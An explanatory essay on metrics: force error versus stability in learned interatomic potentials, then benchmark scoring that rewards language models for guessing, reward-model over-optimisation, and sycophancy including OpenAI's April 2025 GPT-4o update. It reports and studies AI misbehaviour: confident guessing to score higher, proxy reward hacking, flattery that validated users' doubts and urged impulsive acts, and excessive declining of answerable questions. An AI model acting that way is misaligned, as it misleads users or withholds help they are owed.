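More training data did not reliably fix the problem, and force error did not always register when it did. When the researchers increased the data from 10,000 structures to 90,000, GemNet-T's force error stayed at 0.7 and its stable time went from 25 to 20 picoseconds. DeepPot-SE's force error also barely changed, from 5.8 to 5.9, but it now completed every run. (Its error in diffusivity rose to 0.35, so the earlier 0.04 was probably partly luck.)

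The results for small molecules were similar. On naphthalene, SphereNet had a force error of 1.5 and stayed stable for 6 of 300 picoseconds, while DeepPot-SE had an error of 13.4 and stayed stable for 246. However, a model can have both low force error and stability. NequIP had the lowest force error on all four molecules and completed every run, although it was also the slowest model.

Force error was a good guide to simulation performance for LiPS. Seven of the nine models lasted for all or nearly all of the 50-picosecond runs, and those with lower force error tended to give more accurate diffusivities. GemNet-T was best on both, with a force error of 1.3 and a diffusivity error of 0.24, against a correct diffusivity of 1.35. NequIP had errors of 3.7 and 0.34, and PaiNN 11.7 and 0.40. Atoms in this solid move less than those in a liquid or a flexible molecule, so the simulations probably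 stayed closer to the training data. They were also a tenth as long as the water simulations. Because most models didn't collapse, the remaining differences between them depended on the accuracy of their forces.

### Nanocrystals, heat and pressure

The problem persists in newer models. Usman and colleagues trained five of them on a tiny crystal of cadmium selenide, a semiconductor, and tried to simulate the crystal with each for a nanosecond at 300 K (27 °C). They counted a model as stable if its simulation finished without a numerical failure and without triggering checks for impossible shapes or forces.

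If a model failed, the researchers used active learning to find out what it lacked. They trained ten copies of it on different selections of the data and looked for simulated states in which the copies disagreed. They then calculated the correct forces for some of those states with DFT, added them to the training data and tried again.

| Model | Force error (meV/Å) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Allegro | 12 | unstable after 95 added configurations |
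| MACE | 24 | stable after 34 added configurations |
| NequIP | 28 | stable with no added data |
| PaiNN | 34 | unstable after 100 added configurations |
| SchNet | 89 | failed within 40 picoseconds, and added data did not help |

Force error was such a poor guide partly because of how the researchers made the test set. All 3,000 original snapshots came from one 7.5-picosecond DFT simulation, and the researchers used 1,000 for training and held back 2,000. Many held-out snapshots were therefore within a few femtoseconds of a training snapshot, while the nanosecond simulation was more than 130 times as long as the one that supplied the data. The study covers one crystal at one temperature from one starting structure, so it doesn't show that NequIP is the most stable model in general.

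*MLIP Arena* (2025) applies harsher tests to models meant to work for most elements. One test heats simulated mixtures of atoms from 300 to 3,000 K, and another also raises the pressure to 500 gigapascals, more than at the centre of the Earth. ORBv2, the fastest model in these tests, could not sustain simulations at the highest pressures. A third test simulates hydrogen burning in oxygen, which should form water. ORBv2 produced almost none, and models' success in this test was unrelated to their accuracy on bulk crystals.

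Force error still has some value despite these failures. *Dyna-Mat* (2026) tested 15 such general-purpose models against DFT simulations and found that, on average, those with lower force errors also gave better simulation results. For some materials, though, a model with low force error got the structure badly wrong. Force error can therefore help in choosing a model for use across many materials, but anyone studying a single material still has to test the model on it.

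The properties that researchers use to check a simulation can also miss differences in accuracy between models. In *Benchmarking machine-learning interatomic potentials using classical force fields* (2026), models that differed in accuracy gave similar radial distribution functions on two of the three systems tested, apart from some unstable runs. A good match on that property is therefore weak evidence that a model's forces are accurate.

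### When test error predicts physical properties

In *Learning Smooth and Expressive Interatomic Potentials for Physical Property Prediction*, Fu, Wood and colleagues (2025) argue that test error can be a useful guide once a model has passed a separate test of whether it conserves energy in a simulation.

The total energy of an isolated group of atoms should stay constant. A model can help ensure this by predicting the energy *E* and calculating the forces from its slope, **F** = −∇*E*. The forces then do no net work on atoms that return to where they started. Some models save time by predicting the forces directly, but the net work around a closed loop may then not be zero. If atoms gained 0.01% in energy on each loop, their energy would double after about 7,000 loops.

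Calculating forces from an energy is not sufficient, because a simulation moves in jumps and can mishandle an energy that changes abruptly. For the standard simulation method, the energy drift over a time *T* with steps of length Δ*t* is at most

*C*Δ*t*² + *C*ₙΔ*t*ⁿ*T*.

The first term is a fluctuation that doesn't grow with time, while the second grows by an amount that depends on how smooth the predicted energy is. Here *n* is the number of times one can differentiate the energy and still get a continuous, bounded result, and *C*ₙ increases with the size of the derivatives. A smoother energy therefore allows longer simulations with the same time step.

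Seemingly harmless design choices can break this smoothness. To save time, some models consider only a fixed number of each atom's nearest neighbours. When a tiny movement replaces one of these neighbours with another, the predicted energy jumps. Tests on individual snapshots rarely reveal this, because the predictions on either side of the jump can be accurate.

Fu and colleagues measured the effect by changing one design choice at a time in their own model, eSEN. On inorganic crystals, the standard version had a force error of 43.96 meV/Å. A version that predicted forces directly had an error of 43.62, and one with a limit on neighbours had an error of 44.11. By force error there was almost nothing to choose between them, but only the standard version conserved energy in simulations of materials outside the training data. (On organic molecules, the direct version also had a clearly higher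 force error.)

Lower test error went with better predictions of which crystals are stable, even when the comparison included models that predict forces directly. The same did not hold across all the models for thermal conductivity, because it depends on the second and third derivatives of the energy. The direct-force model eqV2 was second only to eSEN at predicting stable crystals, but its thermal conductivity error was 1.68, against 0.34 for eSEN and 0.55 for SevenNet, which was weaker on crystal stability. Among the models that conserved energy, lower test error did go with more accurate thermal conductivity.

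Vibrational entropy followed the same pattern. Researchers calculate it by moving atoms slightly and measuring how the forces change. When atoms were moved 0.01 Å, eqV2's average error was 224 J/K/mol, compared with 13 for eSEN. Moving them 0.2 Å cut eqV2's error to 26. Although eqV2's force errors were small relative to the forces themselves, they were large relative to the changes in force that the 0.01 Å moves produced.

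### Adding a precondition to a metric

The fix is to reject any model that fails the simulation test and then rank the rest by test error. The 2022 results for water show why the simulation test should come first, although the test in that case is stability instead of energy conservation. Among the models trained on 90,000 structures, GemNet-T had the lowest force error, but its simulations lasted only 20 picoseconds. Only NequIP, DeepPot-SE and SphereNet completed every run. Their force errors were 1.4, 5.9 and 14.8, and their errors in diffusivity were 0.18, 0.35 and 2.26, so the two errors rank these models in the same order. Three models are too few to prove much, but neither stability nor force error would have given this ranking by itself.

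A weighted average of the two metrics would work less well, because a model could make up for a failed simulation with slightly more accurate forces, which wouldn't help someone who needs the simulation to finish. Making energy conservation a precondition also keeps most of the convenience of test error. Developers can check energy conservation with a limited set of simulations and use test error, which takes much less computation, for everyday comparisons. They don't need the specialist knowledge that many physical properties require.

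Requiring energy conservation, however, rules out only some of the failures that matter. A model can conserve its own predicted energy while that energy is wrong. GemNet-T calculates its forces from an energy and still collapsed in simulations of water. Kang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *The energetics of force errors in machine-learned molecular dynamics*, show that the damage also depends on how the atoms are moving. The true energy changes at a rate equal to the sum, over all atoms, of each atom's force error times its velocity in the direction of that error. An error at right angles to an atom's motion therefore has no immediate effect on the true energy. In a simulated battery interface, they started the same atoms moving in two different directions. The largest force error was 11.6% higher in one case than in the other, but the change in true energy was 36.1% smaller.

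eSEN itself shows how a model can pass one test and do badly on another. *MLIP Arena* ranks it among the best models at predicting how a crystal's energy changes when it is squeezed or stretched. But when the test uses only two atoms, eSEN's energy often fails to rise steadily as they come together, as it should. Errors in the forces between pairs of atoms may cancel out in a crystal and reappear elsewhere. Someone studying collisions between atoms would therefore need a different precondition from someone studying heat flow in crystals.

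Some developers now report several such checks. Peng, Huang and colleagues (2026) state in *E2Former-V3* that average force error "does not rank dynamical usability". They follow their force errors with 54 short simulations, an energy-conservation check and a nanosecond run of a protein in water. All the runs finished, but the simulated water was about 7.5% too dense.

Developers can also make simulation part of training. In *Stability-Aware Training of Machine Learning Force Fields with Differentiable Boltzmann Estimators*, Raja, Amin and colleagues (2024) run many simulations at once until a set fraction become unstable. They rewind the unstable ones to just before they failed and adjust the model until its simulations match a known property, such as a radial distribution function. This needs no new quantum calculations, and the models were more stable than ones trained only on energies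 and forces, including some trained on 50 times as much data. Because training now also optimises the known property, researchers need other properties to test whether the model has improved more generally.

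## Exams marked right or wrong, and guessing

A language model can say that it doesn't know an answer, but most benchmarks give it no credit for doing so. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this helps to explain why chatbots still make confident false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI.

### Why guessing pays

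Suppose an exam gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so its expected score is about 1/365, while abstaining scores 0. Guessing never scores lower than abstaining, and its expected score is higher whenever the model has any chance of being right.

Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing. On the remaining 40, the first responds "I don't know" and the second guesses, with a one-in-ten chance of being right each time. The first scores 60 and the second scores 64 on average, so a developer who keeps the model with the higher accuracy will keep the second, even though it also gives an average of 36 wrong answers.

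Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". In the tenth, WildBench, a language model gives other models' replies to real users' requests a mark out of 10. The marking instructions suggest a 3 or 4 for a reply that doesn't help the user and a 5 or 6 for a fair reply that contains factual errors, so a model being tested may still score higher by guessing than by saying "I don't know".

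The argument also depends on exams influencing training. In reinforcement learning, the exam's marking scheme can serve directly as the reward. *TruthRL* (2025) found that a reward with only two values, one for right answers and one for everything else, soon reduced abstention to nearly zero, while a reward with a middle value for abstaining preserved it. Public benchmarks have a less direct influence. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that changing a benchmark's scoring changes what a model learns only if the benchmark doubles as training data. Otherwise, benchmarks influence models through developers, who choose data, methods and final versions partly by the scores.

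### Errors that begin in pretraining

Kalai and colleagues make a separate claim, which does not involve exams, about where false answers come from. A model trained on thousands of obituaries learns that a date follows "She was born on". If the woman's birthday never appeared in the training data, the best the model can do under cross-entropy, a proper scoring rule, is to spread its probability over the year. That forecast is sensible, but to write the sentence the model has to pick one date, which will be wrong about 364 times in 365, even if the training data contain no errors.

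The formal version compares writing with an easier task, judging whether a statement is valid. The test statements are half true ones from the training distribution and half random false ones, and the judge accepts any statement to which the model gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − *V*/*E* − *δ*.

Here *V* is the number of valid statements and *E* is the number of false ones. The ratio *V*/*E* is small for birthdays, since each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, *δ*, measures how far the model's probabilities are from matching the training text overall, and training on cross-entropy tends to keep it small. A model that can't tell true birthdays from false ones must therefore often write false birthdays.

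For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the hallucination rate after pretraining should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the data appear once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. The reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, is that if many facts have turned up only once, there are probably many more that haven't turned up at all. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because the training data mention each of them many times.

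The theory uses a narrow idea of truth. *Innovation* (2026) notes that the 2024 framework it builds on counts any statement the source documents could contain as a fact, whether or not it is true. The bound also applies only while the model's probabilities still match its training text. Later training can break that match by teaching the model to say "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that models have only partly learned to do this because of how exams are scored.

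### A penalty for wrong answers

Suppose a right answer still earns 1 point and abstaining 0, but a wrong answer costs *L* points. A model whose answer has a probability *p* of being right can expect to score

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*).

This is above 0 when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). An examiner who wants models to answer only when they are more than *t* confident should therefore set the penalty at *t*/(1 − *t*).

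| Confidence threshold *t* | Penalty | Expected score if 50% sure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 |

With a threshold of 0.75, a model that is 50% sure has an even chance of gaining 1 point or losing 3, so its expected score is −1 and it should abstain. A model that is 80% sure can expect 0.2 and should answer. (The 2025 paper prints the penalty for 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

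Exams for people, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers for decades. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) propose adding such penalties to mainstream benchmarks and stating the penalty in each question, which they call an open rubric. A model can then guess when there is no penalty for errors and hold back when the penalty is high. If the penalty is hidden, the ranking depends on the examiner's choice, because a model that guesses often will do best under a low penalty and a cautious one under a high penalty.

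### Two OpenAI models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* describes the ideal as answering as many questions correctly as possible while minimising wrong answers, and it counts unattempted questions separately. But developers have often reported only accuracy. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports the correct, wrong and unattempted figures for two of the company's smaller models. The last three rows of the table show how these models score under different penalties for wrong answers.

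| | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 24% | 22% |
| Wrong | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |
| Score with no penalty | 24 | 22 |
| Score with a penalty of 1 | −51 | −4 |
| Score with a penalty of 3 | −201 | −56 |

The o4-mini model has slightly higher accuracy than the other model, but it gives nearly three times as many wrong answers. A penalty of only 0.05 per wrong answer is enough to reverse the ranking. With a penalty of 1, both models do worse than one that never answers, which would score 0.

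Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison with GPT-5-mini. It got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. They then told both models that there was no penalty and that they should always guess. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose to 21.8%, just above o4-mini's 20.2%, so o4-mini's earlier lead came from guessing more often. GPT-5-mini's wrong answers rose to 76.7%, which means that only about 9% of its extra answers were right.

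The same result is the best defence of accuracy. If every model always guesses, accuracy compares their knowledge without also measuring their willingness to guess. Accuracy is also reasonable where people can check answers easily. A programmer who can run a suggested fix loses a little time if it fails and gains a lot if it works, so she would rather have a guess than nothing.

Kalai and colleagues also tested whether scoring affects which methods a developer would adopt. To reduce false answers, they had Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 answer each question twice, check whether the two answers agreed, and abstain if they didn't. With no rubric in the question, this simple method cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42% but raised its score with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer from 0.05 to 0.28. The other three models also lost accuracy and gained under the penalty,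 so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the method.

When the questions included the scoring rule, the method raised the scores of all four models at every penalty tested, including zero, where the models picked the better of their two answers instead of abstaining. Without the method, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, even though the questions included the score for abstaining.

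### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of the same name from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. It tests how well models recall facts without search tools in fields such as law, health and software. The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty for a wrong answer equals the credit for a right one. Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model did not get right.

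The top score was 13 in early 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index*, and 67 by December, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The figures marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview, early 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 54% | 79% |
| Wrong | about 41% | about 12% |
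| Declined or partly right | about 5% | about 9% |
| Net score | 13 | 67 |
| Hallucination rate | 88% | about 57% |

Wrong answers fell by about 29 percentage points while right answers rose by 25, so most of the improvement came from knowing more rather than declining to answer more often. Claude Fable 5.2 still gave a wrong answer to over half of the questions it didn't get right. The table compares models from two companies on different sets of questions. Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October, which lowered most models' scores, so the table probably understates the improvement.

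A model can rank first for accuracy and still be poor at declining questions it can't answer correctly. In April, Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-5.5 as the most accurate model, at 57%. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* reported that it also led Artificial Analysis's overall Intelligence Index. But its hallucination rate was 86%, according to figures on the blog Live in the Future.

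The hallucination rate is a poor guide by itself, because a model that declines every question has a rate of 0%. In June the lowest rate Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone. A model that small can't store much knowledge, so it was presumably declining almost every question.

Combining the hallucination rate with accuracy can also lower a model's score when it answers one more question correctly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* bases 10% of the Intelligence Index on accuracy on the benchmark and another 5% on one minus the hallucination rate. Suppose a model gets 79 questions out of 100 right, gets 12 wrong and declines 9. It earns 7.90 points for accuracy and 2.14 for avoiding hallucination, or 10.04 in total. If it then answers one of the declined questions correctly, its accuracy points rise to 8.00. But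 its 12 wrong answers are now a larger share of the 20 questions it hasn't got right, so its points for avoiding hallucination fall to 2.00 and its total to 10.00. The net score doesn't have this problem, since it always rises by 1 for an extra right answer.

In most other parts of the Index, each attempt still either passes or fails. On a legal benchmark outside the Index, Artificial Analysis now gives no credit to work that contains a serious false statement, even if it meets every other requirement.

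### Training with a penalty

Experiments with small open models suggest that training can make them abstain selectively. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) used a reward that scored admitting uncertainty above giving a wrong answer. After this training, Qwen3-8B, which had rarely abstained, declined 55.2% of the factual questions in PopQA. Accuracy fell by less than 15% in relative terms, because the model mostly declined questions it would otherwise have got wrong. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate credit for abstaining also reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

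Penalising wrong answers too heavily can stop a model from answering at all. Suppose a model gets 30% of questions right and can't tell which ones. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention 0, answering has an expected score of −0.4, so training pushes the model to abstain on everything, including questions it could have learned to answer. Once it always abstains, every attempt earns the same reward, and reinforcement learning has no better attempt to reinforce. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor* (2026) derives this collapse and presents it as a caveat to the remedy of Kalai and colleagues.

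Training with one fixed penalty also teaches a model only one threshold. A hospital and a quiz app would need separately trained versions, as *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out. The alternative is to train the model to state its confidence and let each user decide what to accept. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives a reward for this by rescaling the threshold penalty and averaging it over all thresholds from 0 to 1. The result is

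*y* − (*p* − *y*)²,

where *p* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards being right, and the second is the Brier score. A model that is 50% sure does best by saying so. A user who wants at least 75% confidence can then discard the answer, while a user who is happy with 30% can keep it.

### Whether models know when they are unsure

A penalty for wrong answers rewards a model for taking into account its chance of being right. But as *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes, it doesn't ensure that the model can estimate that chance. There is evidence that models have some of the information they need to do so. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) estimated GPT-4o's confidence from the probabilities it gave to possible answers. This confidence predicted both whether the model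 would be right and whether it would abstain. When the instructions set no confidence threshold for answering, GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain at a confidence of about 77%.

Following a stated threshold is harder. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) tested 12 versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using the kind of open rubric that Kalai and colleagues recommend. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions on average. When Moon added a line telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain", abstention rose to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points, when it should have raised it, so the models were responding to the option to abstain and not to the threshold.

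Lack of self-knowledge can't fully explain this. In another test, Moon told each model the probability that its answer was correct, so it only had to compare two numbers, and its decisions still barely depended on the threshold. Applying the threshold outside the model works better in principle, because a program can compare a confidence estimate with any threshold, but the estimate has to be good. When Moon adjusted the estimates on one set of questions and used them on another, the results at a threshold of 0.75 were worse than with the "I abstain" line alone.

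Larger models seem to do better. The four commercial models that Kalai and colleagues tested abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough to avoid negative scores. Anyone who uses an open rubric needs to vary the threshold, because a high rate of abstention at one threshold could just reflect the wording.

### Who sets the threshold

The right penalty depends on how much harm a wrong answer could do. Kalai and colleagues contrast making up a meaning for an acronym with making up a weight limit for a lift. An answer that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.2 with a penalty of 1 and −0.6 with a penalty of 3, so a model should answer under the first penalty and abstain under the second. They think a net score, which implies a 50% threshold, is better than no penalty but doesn't suit every use. They propose testing each model at several stated thresholds, which avoids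 the need to agree on one.

They acknowledge that the exam still differs from ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how confident it should be before answering. The model has to infer the stakes from the question. An exam with an open rubric doesn't test this, so a model could follow every stated threshold perfectly and still be too ready to guess about lifts.

A model could also decline too often. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that GPT-oss-20B declined 55.93% of its questions, GPT-5-mini 49.67% and Claude Sonnet 4 49.40%, and warns that declining so often can severely limit a model's usefulness. Those figures alone don't show that the models were wrong to decline. When GPT-5-mini had to guess on SimpleQA, about 91% of its extra answers were false, and most users would be better off without them.

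A fairer test counts abstentions separately for questions a model should answer and questions it should decline. In *Know2Guess* (2026), Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it should have answered. Qwen3.5-9B declined 92% of the questions it should have declined and 6% of those it should have answered. Qwen3-8B would score better on a test that counted only false answers to unanswerable questions, but Qwen3.5-9B had the higher overall reliability, 0.57 against 0.47.

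### False answers in everyday use

Developers can change how often their models admit ignorance. Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate of 88% on AA-Omniscience in early 2026, and two versions of Gemini 4 had rates of 4% in December, the lowest of any models listed. It is much less clear that new exams caused the drop, or that people now receive fewer false answers as a result. Developers also changed their models' training data and methods over the same period, and AA-Omniscience tests memory without the search tools that many people's chatbots use. To isolate the effect of the exam, a developer would have to select one model by accuracy and another by a penalised score from the same set of candidates, then count the false answers each gave to real users.

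## Human approval as the measure of a good answer

Much of what people ask chatbots for, such as a wedding speech or advice about a difficult colleague, has no answer key. Developers therefore ask people which answers they prefer and train models to produce more like those. Approval reflects qualities that are hard to put into a marking scheme, such as clarity, tact and humour, but it also reflects how much people like being agreed with.

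### From votes to a reward

Training involves far too many answers for people to judge them all, so developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict what people would think. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, set out the standard method. People read two answers to the same prompt and choose one. The reward model gives each answer a score *R*, and the gap between the scores implies a probability that someone will prefer answer A to answer B:

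1 / (1 + exp(*R*(B) − *R*(A))).

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers the higher-scoring one. Equal scores imply an even chance, a lead of 1 implies 73%, and a lead of 2 implies 88%. The reward model's training loss is the cross-entropy between these probabilities and the choices people made.

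Reinforcement learning then adjusts the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The reward model has only seen answers from the original chatbot, so its scores become less trustworthy as the new answers come to look different. Developers usually limit this by subtracting a penalty from the reward, which makes the quantity to maximise

average *R* − *λ* × KL.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model has moved from the original, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. To calculate the divergence, one samples answers from the trained model, divides the probability it gives each answer by the probability the original gives it, and averages the natural logarithms of these ratios. An unchanged model has a divergence of 0. A model that gives only answers that made up a tenth of the original's output, in the same proportions as before, has a divergence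 of log 10, or about 2.3.

### Over-optimising a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when this process goes too far. Collecting enough human votes would have cost too much, so they replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used its labels on 100,000 pairs of answers to train and test smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model's answers against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

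They optimised against the proxy using either reinforcement learning or best-of-*n* sampling, in which the language model generates *n* answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Best-of-*n* sampling doesn't change the language model, but the selected answers still diverge from its usual ones by log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 5.9 for *n* = 1,000.

With either method, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues defined *d* as the square root of the divergence and found that these curves fitted the gold score well:

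- best-of-*n* sampling: *d*(*α* − *βd*)
- reinforcement learning: *d*(*α* − *β* log *d*)

The constants *α* and *β* depend on the proxy. A larger *α* makes the early gain steeper, and a larger *β* makes it wear off sooner. For best-of-*n*, the gold score peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at *d* = exp(*α*/*β* − 1) and returns to its starting value at about 2.7 times that distance. A developer who keeps optimising can therefore lose the entire gain while the proxy score rises steadily.

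The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using values of *n* up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for values up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A language model five times as large benefited less from the optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. Penalising divergence didn't improve the gold score at any level of divergence. It mostly had the same effect as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

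### Why the proxy keeps rising

The proxy's score rises because the optimisation selects answers for that score and has no access to the gold score. This alone doesn't explain why the gold score should fall. Suppose the proxy equals the gold score plus random noise, and the gold score and the noise are normally distributed with the same variance. Selecting for high proxy scores then favours good answers and high noise equally, so the average gold score keeps rising, by half a point for each point the proxy gains.

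Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to answers unlike any the proxy was trained on. Suppose, for example, that the true quality of an answer *w* hundred words long is 6*w* − *w*², and that the proxy was trained only on answers of 100 and 200 words, with qualities of 5 and 8. The straight line 2 + 3*w* fits both points exactly.

| Length in words | True quality | Proxy's score |
|---|---|---|
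| 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 200 | 8 | 8 |
| 300 | 9 | 11 |
| 400 | 8 | 14 |
| 600 | 0 | 20 |

Optimising the proxy improves answers until they reach 300 words and then makes them worse, but the proxy's scores don't show the change. Learned force fields fail in a similar way when a simulation moves atoms into positions that weren't in the training data.

Not every flawed proxy leads to this rise and fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount, which does no harm because the ranking of answers stays the same. It also describes work by Khalaf and colleagues, who found conditions under which the true score rises throughout, falls from the start, or falls and then recovers.

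### More votes and fresher votes

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the amount of data affects over-optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The achievable gain in the gold score was roughly proportional to

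√min(log *M*, *K*),

where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the divergence that the developer allows. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in their results.

Once the divergence *K* passes roughly log *M*, where *M* is the number of comparisons, more optimisation brings no further gain and risks a loss. Because of the logarithm, collecting more votes is an inefficient way to make further optimisation safe. Doubling the useful divergence requires squaring the number of comparisons, for example from 1,000 to a million, and even that raises the gain by only about 41%.

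Collecting votes on the model's latest answers should help more, because it adds data where the proxy is extrapolating. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues predicted that splitting the same distance *d* into *k* rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add *βd* log *k* to the gold score. The second round would add 0.69*βd* and the fourth only 0.29*βd*. Wolf and colleagues saw a similar pattern over four rounds with small models. Over-optimisation shrank with each round, and for most methods the gains faded after three. Training each reward model on all the votes so far worked much better than using only the latest ones, but some over-optimisation remained after four rounds with every method they tried.

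Developers can also train a chatbot directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model, but this doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's verdicts as the gold score and found that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning fitted these methods too.

All of these experiments treat the gold model's choices as correct by definition, so they measure only how far a reward model departs from the votes. As Gao and colleagues acknowledge, the experiments can't show how much the votes differ from what people actually want. A reward model that matched the votes perfectly would still reproduce every bias in them.

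### A small bias towards agreement

The best-documented of these biases is a preference for answers that agree with the user. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes how Sharma and colleagues analysed existing preference data and found that people were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

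Training can turn a slight preference into a strong habit. For a fixed reward model, the objective with the KL penalty is highest when each answer's original probability is multiplied by exp(*R*/*λ*) and the results are rescaled to add up to 1. If people choose an agreeable answer over an equally good disagreeing one 55% of the time, the agreeable answer's reward is higher by 0.2. If the original model agreed with users half of the time and *λ* is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e², or about 7.4, so the model agrees 88% of the time. With *λ* at 0.05, it agrees 98% of the time. The trained model agrees much more often than the voters asked for, even though the reward model represents their votes accurately.

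*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how biased votes amplify a model's agreement with users. It proposes changing the training so that agreement can't increase, while keeping the model as close as possible to the one ordinary training would have produced. Developers can only correct a bias this way if they already know about it. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before April 2025, but its pre-release tests did not cover it.

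### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided the behaviour was unacceptable, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

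OpenAI's first, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback, which had produced answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". According to the longer account, OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, covering such things as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Its other changes concerned the model's memory of past conversations and its use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

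Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. So did its A/B tests, in which a small share of users received the new model and the company compared their reactions with everyone else's. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI decided to release the model because of the favourable test results despite the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

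The A/B tests were a weak check on this update. They tracked thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and how much people used the model. The thumbs ratings were also part of the new reward, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well on both the reward and the tests. None of these measures separates users who are pleased with good advice from users who are pleased that the model praised a bad plan. An A/B test also ends before most people find out how their plans turned out.

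OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published no figures for the separate effect of each change. The reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings may therefore have played a smaller part than it seems.

### Hearts, thumbs and goodbyes

Meta tested a similar reward and did publish figures. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) based the reward on the heart emoji that people could attach to a reply from the company's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies received one. The researchers trained a reward model on a million replies to predict which ones would receive a heart, and combined it with separate rewards for helpfulness and safety. They then gave three versions of the chatbot to different groups of users.

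| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Effect on the other scores |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | small loss of helpfulness, some loss of safety |
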